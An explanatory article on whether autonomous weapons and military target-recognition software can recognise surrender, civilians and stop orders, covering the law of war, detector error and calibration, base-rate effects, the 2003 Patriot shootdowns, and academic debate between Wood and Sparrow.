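# Military AI that cannot recognise surrender, civilians or an order to stop

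## What the law of war asks a weapon's user to recognise

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets and, in some weapons, to attack them without a further human decision. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, permits attacks on some people and forbids attacks on others, and a soldier can gain its protection within seconds by surrendering. So software that finds targets very well can still be bad at recognising the signals that should make it hold fire.

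Suppose an armed drone patrols farmland near a front line, with instructions to attack enemy soldiers and nobody choosing its targets. Its camera picks up a soldier in enemy uniform who has dropped a rifle and raised both hands, and is probably surrendering. Two hundred metres further on, a man is crossing a field with a long-handled hoe over one shoulder. He is probably a farmer, though from above a hoe can look a lot like a rifle. Then a radio message orders the drone to break off and fly home. The message may come from the drone's own headquarters or from an enemy imitating it.

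This invented scene contains three recognition problems. The soldier was a lawful target a minute ago but no longer is, while the farmer never was one. The third problem is recognising who sent the radio message, because the targets themselves may not have changed.

### The weapons and the software

Narrow military AI is software built or trained for a limited military task, with no general understanding of the war around it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, trained such software to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. This software can label every truck correctly but contain no information about whether the crew has just surrendered.

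An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House ordered the department to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. It explains that the weapon's sensors detect signals such as heat, shape or movement, which the weapon compares with a target profile, the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target. A profile might consist of a military vehicle's radar signature and speed. As an example already in service, the ICRC cites anti-missile defences on warships, which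 detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves. Air defences like these mostly run on simple fixed rules, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing AI.

The definition is broad enough to include missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They contrast it with a much narrower definition that Britain's defence ministry used to apply, which required an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons. Whether someone says such weapons exist yet often depends on which definition they have in mind.

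A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides whether to attack. For example, American forces use the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to combine sensor data and pick out possible targets. If the drone in the field only sent an operator its pictures with a box drawn around each suspected soldier, it would also be a decision-support system, and the operator would have to notice the raised hands. The ICRC warns that people under time pressure tend to over-trust what the machine proposes, so having a person make the decision does not guarantee that anyone looks closely at what each box contains.

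### The rules in Additional Protocol I

Most of the relevant rules are in a 1977 treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. It applies mainly to wars between states.

The law of war starts from the principle of distinction. Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Scholars disagree over whether this rule can prohibit a whole type of weapon or only particular attacks, but on either reading someone must make these distinctions.

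Article 41 prohibits attacking anyone who is hors de combat, a French phrase meaning out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, such as by raising their hands, and people whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape, so a wounded man who keeps shooting may still be attacked.

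Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat, or who "should be recognized" as such in the circumstances. An attacker who overlooked a white flag therefore has no excuse if a reasonable person in the same position would have seen it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a journal article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, accepts this reading. It says that what the attacker believed is irrelevant, and that combatants "(or combat systems)" must be able to recognise and respond to an expressed wish to surrender. For people too badly hurt to fight, it says the attacker must either be able to recognise their condition or work under limits that prevent an attack unless the enemy is clearly still able to fight.

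Article 40 deals with the extreme case. It forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors, to threaten the enemy with that, or to conduct hostilities "on this basis". A single missed surrender falls far short of this. The case is less clear when a commander sends out a weapon to hunt people, knowing that nothing they do can make it stop, because the effect on anyone in the area resembles that of the forbidden order. Whether this breaches the article depends on how broadly "on this basis" is read.

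A surrender can also be fake. Article 37 bans perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting and then betraying their trust in a legal protection. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. A soldier who raises his hands while holding a grenade, meaning to throw it at whoever comes to take prisoners, is committing perfidy. The article permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. A forged radio order to a drone seems to be a ruse, because it exploits the drone's response to orders from its own side rather than anyone's respect for a protected status. A forged message offering to negotiate under a flag of truce might be perfidy. The drone's owner therefore has a legal complaint about a false surrender but probably not about a false command, and has to guard against false commands by securing the radio link.

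The farmer's protection starts with Article 50, which defines a civilian as, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the person as a civilian, so uncertainty about whether the farmer is holding a hoe or a rifle counts in his favour. The article sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Because recognition software generally produces a score for how well an object fits a category, somebody has to choose the score at which the drone stops treating the man as a civilian.

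Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under the usual legal test, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects; if that harm follows directly from the act; and if the act serves one side against the other. A farmer is a lawful target while burying a mine beside a road, but not while hoeing beans the next morning. A neighbour who sells bread to soldiers is not a lawful target either. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* classes members of an organised armed group that is fighting a state as combatants, whom American forces may attack at any time. They can be targeted because of their membership, which a camera is even less likely to reveal than conduct.

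Article 57 lists the precautions for applying these rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and that the Protocol does not otherwise forbid attacking it. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Even after launch, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection.

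A stop order matters in law because it is how a person carries out that last duty once the weapon is in the air, although the Protocol has no article about radio commands to weapons. An officer who has seen a mistake cannot correct it if the drone rejects a genuine order as a forgery, but a drone that accepts every order can be switched off by the enemy.

"Becomes apparent" also implies an observer. A pilot who spots children beside the target knows at once that something has changed. But if a drone's camera records a white flag, its software has no category for white flags, and no operator is looking at the picture, it is hard to say that anything has become apparent to anyone.

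### Which states the rules bind

Several major military powers have not joined the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but have not ratified it. India, Israel and Türkiye do not appear on the list of parties at all. Russia, China, Britain, France, Ukraine and both Koreas are parties.

States outside the treaty still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they believe the law requires it. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) sets out the ICRC's list of these rules. The list includes most of the duties above and applies them to civil wars as well as to wars between states, though not always in the same wording.

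| Duty | Protocol I | Rule in Henckaerts | Difference in the customary wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones | Art. 48 | 1, 7 | None of substance |
| Spare civilians unless and while they take a direct part in hostilities | Art. 51 | 6 | None of substance |
| Spare people who are hors de combat | Art. 41 | 47 | Omits "should be recognized" |
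| Never order, threaten or fight for no survivors | Art. 40 | 46 | None of substance |
| Commit no perfidy | Art. 37 | 65 | None of substance |
| Verify that the target is military | Art. 57 | 16 | None of substance |
| Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that proves protected | Art. 57 | 19 | "Everything feasible" in place of a flat duty |
| Treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian | Art. 50 | None | No rule on the list |

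The omission in Rule 47 could matter for machines. A state outside the treaty might argue that it is responsible only for attacking people whose surrender its forces recognised, and so is not responsible when it uses a weapon that recognises no surrenders. The argument is weak, because the ban on fighting to leave no survivors also binds that state, but it is easier to make under the customary wording than under the treaty.

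The United States opposed the missing rule on doubt for decades. In a 1985 study, the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared, among other things, that an enemy could use it to support war-crimes charges against captured Americans. Until 2023 the Pentagon denied in its manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (2024), by the law lecturer James Schoettler, describes the reversal. Commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise, and the department presents this as its view of customary law. Schoettler notes that the manual gives the view of only one department, which reserves the right to change it. He still expects experts to treat the statement as the American position, and asks the government to clarify its status. The United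 States also disputed the ICRC's method of identifying customary law in a letter published in 2007, so a rule's place on the ICRC's list is strong evidence, but not proof, that it binds everyone.

### Duties of people, failures of machines

All of these duties fall on people and the states they serve; a drone, like a rifle, cannot itself break the law. The ICRC stresses that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and the texts fit that view. Article 57 is about "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the Pentagon's presumption is for "commanders and other decision-makers" to make. Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

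A weapon's failures still bear on whether the people using it have kept the law. If an officer launches a drone knowing from tests that its software cannot recognise raised hands, the officer has knowingly chosen a means of attack that is liable to kill people who are surrendering. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking them, and Article 57 requires whoever decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the Protocol does not forbid it. A drone that cannot detect a surrender cannot make that check for the officer. The officer could have had an operator watch the camera feed, limited the drone to attacking tanks, or used another weapon. A warship's missile defence does not raise this problem when it fires at incoming missiles, because they have no one aboard who could surrender.

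Now suppose that the drone had recognised raised hands reliably in every test but failed once, in smoke, and killed a surrendering soldier. The officer may have done everything feasible, and if so, nobody has broken the law. Some states wrote this allowance for honest error into their acceptance of the Protocol. Austria declared that a commander's decision is to be judged on the information actually available at the time. Algeria interprets "feasible" according to the information and means available at the time.

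*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* traces the same standard to a war-crimes judgment, the Hostages Case, and concludes that the law does not require a pilot to know what only an infantryman could find out. An infantryman clearing a trench must take account of a wounded man's screams, which a pilot overhead cannot hear. This reasoning is weaker if a defender of autonomous weapons extends it to the officer with the drone, who knew even less. A pilot's poor view comes with flying, whereas an officer who sends out a drone with nobody watching has decided how little anyone will know. If choosing a weapon that reveals less to its user lowered the standard, the words "should be recognized" would have much less effect.

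The ICRC holds that the signs of surrender, injury and direct participation in hostilities depend heavily on context and can change quickly. For that reason, it finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. An officer who disagrees and launches such a weapon needs to know beforehand which of those signs the software can detect and how often it gets them wrong.

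## How target recognition works, and why accuracy does not make it harmless

The signs a weapon's software can detect depend on how it processes the camera's images before a strike. Most designs follow roughly the same steps, which the drone over the farmland can again illustrate.

### From picture to attack

The camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels, and a person seen from high up covers very few of them. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of people in infrared drone images, has a size class for people who cover fewer than 200 pixels, which is the area of a patch about ten pixels by twenty. An arm in a patch that size is about one pixel wide. If the camera did not capture the raised hands, no later step can recover them.

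Detection comes next. A neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, draws a box around each region that resembles the objects in its training images and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. Classification labels the box, for example as "tank". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, treats detection and classification as separate stages, but many detectors for ordinary cameras do both in one pass.

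The software then tracks the object by linking its boxes in successive frames, and calculates its speed and direction. Finally, the software compares the object with the target profile. A profile for this drone might require the label "soldier", a score above 0.9 and a position inside a rectangle on the map. If the object meets every condition, the drone attacks.

None of these steps identifies what a person is doing unless an engineer has provided a label for it. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on 1,700 drone images with seven labels: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. "Soldier" is the only label for a person. Shown the farmer, such a detector can label him "soldier", give him an even less suitable label, or fail to detect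 him. The man with his hands up gets the same label as a man shooting at the drone. The dataset treats that label as correct, so the error would not lower the detector's test score.

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for a European defence project with even coarser labels, just "person" and "vehicle". A T-72 tank and a delivery van both counted as vehicles because the civilian training images did not usefully distinguish them. The researchers acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge the threat, and they did not intend the models for operational use.

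Some newer detectors accept a list of labels in ordinary words, which the user can change without retraining the detector. One of them, YOLO-World, was in the European test. An engineer could add "person with raised hands" to its list in a few seconds. But somebody would still have to think of adding the label, test how well it works from the air, and write the rule that makes the weapon hold fire when the detector reports a match.

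### Where to set the firing threshold

Decision theory offers a simple way to choose the score at which the weapon attacks. Let p be the probability that the person in the box is a lawful target, Cw the cost of a wrongful attack, and Cm the cost of missing a lawful target. If the weapon attacks, the expected cost is (1 − p) × Cw, because there is a probability of 1 − p that the person is protected. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × Cm. Attacking is the less costly choice when

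(1 − p) × Cw < p × Cm,

which rearranges to

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the weapon should fire whenever p is above 0.5. If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, so that Cw = 99Cm, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. The values of Cw and Cm have to come from outside the formula. A commander who expects a missed fighter to kill several comrades will set Cm higher than a lawyer reviewing the weapon in peacetime would, and the treaty's rule on doubt raises the threshold. The formula also leaves out a third option, withholding judgement and referring the case to a person.

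A more basic difficulty is that the software produces a score for a label such as "soldier", rather than p, the probability that the person is a lawful target. A person can be a soldier without being a lawful target. Suppose that a score of 0.99 means exactly a 99% chance that the person is a soldier, and that one in twenty soldiers in the area is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If the software cannot tell these soldiers from the others, p is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Even a score of 1 would only raise it to 0.95. If the rule requires p to be at least 0.99, the label alone could never justify firing, but an army that compared the score with the threshold would fire and think that it had followed the rule.

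The score may also misstate how likely the label is to be correct. A detector is calibrated if its scores match its success rate, so that boxes scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of how detectors perform on unfamiliar images, calibration often fails when conditions differ from those in training. Scores can become too high for some classes, object sizes or parts of the image and too low for others. The usual corrections need labelled examples from the new conditions, which in a war means finding out who the people in the pictures really were.

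*Correctness Metric Matters* tested detectors on tiny people in infrared drone images. Among boxes that overlapped a real person reasonably well, the calibration error (roughly the average gap between a detector's confidence and its success rate) was 0.19 with a standard training method and 0.16 with the study's improved method. If an overconfident detector had a gap of 0.16 at the top of its scale, a score of 0.99 would mean a probability of about 0.83. A commander who had agreed to one wrongful attack in a hundred would get about seventeen. The gap at the top of the scale may be smaller than the average, but the commander cannot tell that from the scores.

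### Rare targets and common bystanders

Even a detector with a low, honestly measured error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a drone surveys a town of 10,000 people, 200 of whom are fighters. Its software detects 95% of the fighters and falsely flags 5% of the civilians. It flags 190 fighters and 490 of the 9,800 civilians, so 72% of the 680 people it flags are civilians.

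The software still classified 9,500 of the 10,000 people correctly, so its maker can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, d the share of fighters that the software detects and f the share of civilians that it falsely flags, then the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

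b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Cutting the false-flag rate tenfold, to 0.5%, reduces the number of wrongly flagged civilians to 49, about 21% of the list. That is a large improvement, but most armies would still find one wrongful attack in five intolerable. To meet the 0.99 threshold, the software could flag no more than about two of the 9,800 civilians, or roughly one in 5,000.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | False-flag rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
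|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 200 | 0.02% | 190 | 2 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

The last row applies the original software to a place where half the people are fighters, and only 5% of those flagged are civilians. The software is the same, so readers of a test report cannot use its error rates to estimate how many targets will be civilians unless the report also says where the army will use the software. The example assumes that the error rates stay the same in both places, which is generous to the software, and that an attack follows every flag, which overstates the danger of a system whose operators check each flag carefully.

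### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had an extreme version of this problem during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot uses radar to track objects in the sky, classifies them by how they fly and fires interceptor missiles at them. Its main task in that war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

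On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes how the crew mistook the jet for a missile. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's radar screen showed a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent out a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning to the airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

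The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft met its criteria, which the designers had made very broad to cover the many kinds of such missile available around the world. The board of inquiry did not find a malfunction. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The crew complied with their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

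US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. It found that the transponder's failure led the system to misidentify the jet, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report from the American military's news service. The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the shooting, but listed its failure as one of eight contributory factors. Others included the classification criteria and the absence of the battery's communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States, leaving the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The British account seems better because transponders do fail, and a system that treats an aircraft that isn't transmitting on a certain path as a missile will misidentify a friendly jet whose transponder fails on that path.

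On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. People also misidentified targets. After a Patriot targeted an American F-16, the pilot fired on the Patriot's radar, believing it was part of an enemy air-defence system.

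Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and called the missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to every enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units operating, there were millions of occasions when one of them could have observed a friendly aircraft. Two wrongful shootings in that many observations is an error rate of about one in a million at most, but it also means that two of the eleven engagements described here were against allies.

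These Patriot shootings show that a weapon can apply its categories correctly and still hit the wrong target. They are not direct evidence of how well Patriot would spare civilians, because the dead were military aircrew. Patriot also used fixed rules, whereas newer weapons use trained networks.

### When the world differs from the training images

Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, in which it makes sense for crews to trust and obey an automatic system. The Defense Science Board called that design a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly jets in the air. Trained software is similarly vulnerable to distribution shift, which *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) defines as a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives after deployment. Something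 as ordinary as snow or a change of distance can cause it.

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) measured how distance affects target recognition. They trained a detector on thermal images that the US Army had recorded from the ground in a desert. The images showed four vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a civilian pickup truck, at distances of 1 to 2.5 kilometres. On other images from the same distances, the detector reached a mean average precision of 99.6%. This measure falls when a detector misses objects, draws boxes in the wrong place or gives them the wrong label. At 3 kilometres, 500 metres beyond the farthest training images, the detector scored 37.7%. The score for the tank, which is large and hot, fell least, to 62.2%. The pickup truck's score fell to 16.3%, and fewer than three in ten of the boxes marked "pickup" were right.

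Weather can have a similar effect, even on a model that scores better in clear conditions. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that match pictures to text could tell 18 kinds of military vehicle apart. One model got 55.6% right with no special training, and retraining its final layer on military vehicles raised that to 84.0%. The researchers then scattered small grey dots over the pictures to imitate snow. With 30% of each picture covered, the retrained model got 43.1% right and the original got 49.1%, so a buyer who had compared the two on clear pictures would have chosen the one that did worse in snow.

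In the same experiments, retraining the whole model raised its accuracy on clear pictures to 93.3%, and it then did at least about as well as the untrained version at every level of snow. Larger models generally coped better. The researchers recommend training on images with realistic obstructions. They conclude that nobody can infer robustness from accuracy or size alone, but they don't claim that robustness is out of reach.

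Liezenga and colleagues tested whether armies could use detectors trained on civilian images instead of collecting military ones. They used 3,316 frames of people and vehicles that their project had filmed in France and Norway and never published, so no public model could have learned from them. The best average precision was 29.3%, on the easier of two measures. On the stricter measure, no model got above 10% for small objects seen from the air. The detectors sometimes lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box they drew around it, which the researchers doubt would matter in an operation. They did much better on people who filled a large part of the frame, but people usually look small to a drone searching from a safe height. The researchers concluded that training on military images was still crucial.

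People lying still may be the hardest to detect. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detectors for search-and-rescue drones at heights of 9 to 117 metres and reports coverage of 0 to 7.5% for a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes. It concludes that benchmark scores do not carry over to the field. Missing someone on the ground may save that person's life if the drone is choosing people to attack, but it is dangerous if the software is supposed to check that nobody is lying beside a truck the drone is about to hit.

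None of these groups tested a fielded weapon, and a military's own software, trained on its own footage, should do better than most of the models here. The experiments still indicate what kind of failure to expect. Accuracy can drop steeply, the drop can begin just outside the training conditions, and a good score under familiar conditions does not predict it.

### Deliberate deception and shared mistakes

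Target recognition can fail because of snow, but also because an enemy is deliberately trying to defeat it. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes the technology chief of US Central Command on why Russia had laid car tyres on the wings of its parked bombers. The tyres, which would not stop a person from recognising a bomber at once, were meant to confuse missiles that compare what their sensors pick up with a stored image of the target.

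Patterns designed to fool a detector can have stronger effects. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) fixed a printed pattern to a car's roof and photographed the car from above. The detector's score for the presence of an object fell to between about a fifth and a third of its normal level. This was close to a best case for the attacker, because the detector was old and the researchers knew exactly how it worked. The patterns that worked best in computer simulation also did less well outdoors.

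Tricks like these mostly cause misses, but they can also endanger people who are not trying to deceive anyone. The weapon's owner is likely to respond to the misses by lowering the firing threshold or loosening the target profile, which produces more false alarms among those people.

A thousand drones running the same model share its mistakes. Suppose two sentries each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a farmer's hoe for a rifle. Both will be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so it helps for one to check with the other. Two copies of the same software given the same picture will both be wrong in 5% of cases, so checking with the second copy doesn't help. In practice, two drones would see the farmer from different angles, which helps a little, and two sentries with the same training and fears would not be fully independent. But human mistakes still vary more across an army. A flaw in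 shared software can cause the same wrongful attack wherever the same circumstances arise, until somebody notices the pattern and changes the software.

Buying a second model from another supplier may help less than it seems to. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a camouflage optimised against several models at once. On a 1:18 scale toy car, it succeeded in 66 to 73% of attempts against three groups of detectors. Battlefield conditions are very different, but the result suggests that models with quite different designs can share weaknesses.

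### The argument from narrow competence

These findings support a general argument against treating a weapon's accuracy as proof of its safety. It goes like this:

1. Training and testing make recognition software good at the labels and conditions that they include.
2. Whether an attack on a person is lawful also depends on facts that those labels may leave out, such as whether the person is surrendering.
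3. Getting better at the existing labels does not supply the missing facts.
4. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile.
5. In some places where armies use such weapons, protected people will fit the profile.

It follows that a weapon can be excellent at recognising its targets and still attack people whom the law protects.

The seven-label dataset shows why better recognition does not fill the gap. An improved version of that detector would find more soldiers at longer range, including more who had given up. If the drone attacked everyone it found, it would carry out more wrongful attacks as well as more lawful ones. Large models trained on huge collections of ordinary pictures may learn to register raised hands without anyone intending it, but that makes a difference to the person on the ground only if the target profile uses the information.

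Whether protected people will fit a weapon's target profile depends on where the weapon is used. A warship's missile defence will hardly ever encounter such a person. A drone hunting soldiers over farmland near a front line is almost certain to find, sooner or later, a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The argument therefore applies mainly to weapons aimed at people, and to weapons aimed at vehicles in places where civilians drive similar ones.

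The conclusion is also weaker than some critics of autonomous weapons would like. It does not show that using these weapons is illegal, or that they kill more protected people than soldiers do, since soldiers also shoot farmers and people trying to surrender.

### "A rifle does not discriminate"

Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics in Hamburg, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the legal principle of distinction governs attacks, not weapons. "A rifle does not discriminate", and neither does a grenade or a bomb. The law has never required them to, because its duties fall on people. An autonomous weapon that distinguishes badly is therefore no more unlawful in itself than a bomb, which does not distinguish at all.

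Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilian staff inside. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very well and weapons fairly well. The drone is known to mistake mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians. Wood holds that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be lawful too, and that the attacker would be obliged to choose it because it should kill fewer civilians.

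One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner as a bystander, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood replies that a machine cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, because it only executes a process that a person started. In Wood's view, the attack is the decision to send the drone, and the attacker directed that attack at a command centre.

This argument is persuasive for the command centre. If the choice really is between those two weapons, it would be strange for the law to require the one that kills more people. But the argument depends on a person having identified a specific military objective beforehand, with a rough count of the civilians inside. The drone over the farmland was sent to find soldiers in an area, and whatever it attacks becomes the objective only when the software selects it. If the launch counts as the attack, the attacker has directed force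 at anyone who fits a description, before anybody knows who that will be.

The comparison with a rifle has a similar weakness. A rifle does not need to distinguish between targets because the person holding it looks at the target before firing. When software selects the target, that check either falls to the people who set the profile and chose the area, or is not made at all. Wood does not deny that those people are responsible, and says they must know what their weapon does badly. Wood's thesis is therefore compatible with the argument from narrow competence. It refutes the further claim that poor recognition makes a weapon unlawful everywhere, but users must still find out where the recognition is good enough.

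### Using a limited tool within its limits

Defenders of these weapons often say that, like any tool, they are safe enough if users know their limits and stay within them. Wood also argues this, noting that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm or construction machinery for armoured vehicles, so a commander has to consider whether there is such machinery in the area. The less predictable a weapon is, the fewer the missions on which its use is permissible.

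This principle is reasonable and often works for simple weapons, but the limits of trained software are hard to know. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that performance can drop quickly outside the training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would think irrelevant. In their example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning can fit the weapon to the European test sites and make it worse in tropical settings, even though those were also in its training data. Its users may not notice, because the models are partly opaque and failures can be hard to detect.

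The thermal-camera experiment fits this description. A user who knew about the 99.6% would have had no obvious reason to expect trouble 500 metres further out. Someone had to run the test at 3 kilometres to find the limit, and there are far more combinations of distance, weather, season, clothing and enemy trickery than anyone can test. Wood could reply that armies should restrict such weapons to the conditions they have tested. That would be a safeguard if someone could tell during a battle when the conditions had changed.

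Knowing a system's limits does not necessarily stop militaries from using it. The Defense Science Board wrote that the identification system's poor performance in Iraq was not really a surprise, because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Commanders went to war with the equipment they had, as they usually do.

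A missing label is the easiest limit to identify because anyone can read the list of labels. If the list has no entry for surrender and nobody is watching the camera feed, staying within the weapon's limits means keeping it away from all soldiers, since any of them might surrender. Wood argues that machines can already recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands, and so would not accept such a wide restriction.

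## Why surrender is hard for a machine to recognise

The fullest argument against Wood's confidence came about ten years before Wood's article. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, set aside the usual dispute over civilians by assuming that autonomous weapons could tell military targets from civilian ones. Sparrow argued that such weapons might still be unable to recognise surrender reliably for years, perhaps decades. Sparrow did not think the task was impossible for a machine, since people manage it. The paper is about the ethics of using such weapons rather than their legality.

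Surrender saves lives on both sides. Soldiers who cannot give up often keep fighting and kill some of the people who would otherwise have taken them prisoner. An army whose weapons do not recognise surrender may therefore put its own troops at greater risk.

### Seeing what people are doing

Software can find a tank by its shape. Sparrow thought it might even find enemy soldiers with a crude rule that counts any human-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as a soldier. But that rule would still count a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet. To recognise his surrender, the software has to follow his actions over several seconds and detect that he has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised his hands.

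In 2015 Sparrow wrote that no computer vision system reliably recognised objects in real time, from a moving vehicle, in natural light and across a range of environments. This part of the argument is dated, because ordinary commercial software is now much better at the task.

Distance and camera angle can make a raised arm hard to detect. At 500 metres, a camera without zoom that has 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view covers about 15 centimetres per pixel, so a 70-centimetre arm seen from the side spans between four and five pixels. If the camera points down at 60 degrees, an arm raised straight up spans only about half as many. From directly overhead, it disappears into the outline of the head and shoulders. A zoom lens can make up for distance, but it doesn't change the angle.

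The signs of surrender also depend on who is surrendering. Sparrow and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* between them list the following:

| Who is surrendering | Usual signs |
|---|---|
| Foot soldiers | Laying down weapons and raising hands, showing a white flag, or calling out |
| Tank crew | Turret turned to the rear, hatches open, crew on top of the tank or beside it |
| Warship | Signal flags or lights, or lowering its own flag |
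| Submarine | A message by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag and the crew on deck or in boats |

Sparrow thought machines might well learn to recognise signs of surrender from tanks, ships and submarines, and that infantry in cities and jungles would be the hardest case. He wrote that pilots have no widely agreed way to surrender in air combat, but Wood, following an ICRC commentary, says they can waggle their wings. Wood adds that visual signals are often useless when aircraft fight beyond visual range, but that crews can still surrender over an open radio channel. This works only if the weapon has a receiver tuned to the channel and software that reacts to the message. Similarly, a drone can detect a shouted surrender only if it has a microphone that can pick up a voice over the noise of its motors.

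### Three intentions and the word "clearly"

Sparrow concluded that recognising surrender means recognising intentions, because signals vary and the two sides may not share conventions. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to notice this, and he intends to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent.

Sparrow needed the last of these intentions to explain how a gesture can change what others may do to the person making it. Saying "I promise" under the right conditions creates a promise. Similarly, a person who signals surrender under the right conditions, which include a real intention to stop fighting, thereby surrenders and changes from a lawful target into a protected person. People are very good at reading each other's intentions because their ancestors' survival depended on it. Sparrow expected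 this to be extremely difficult for machines.

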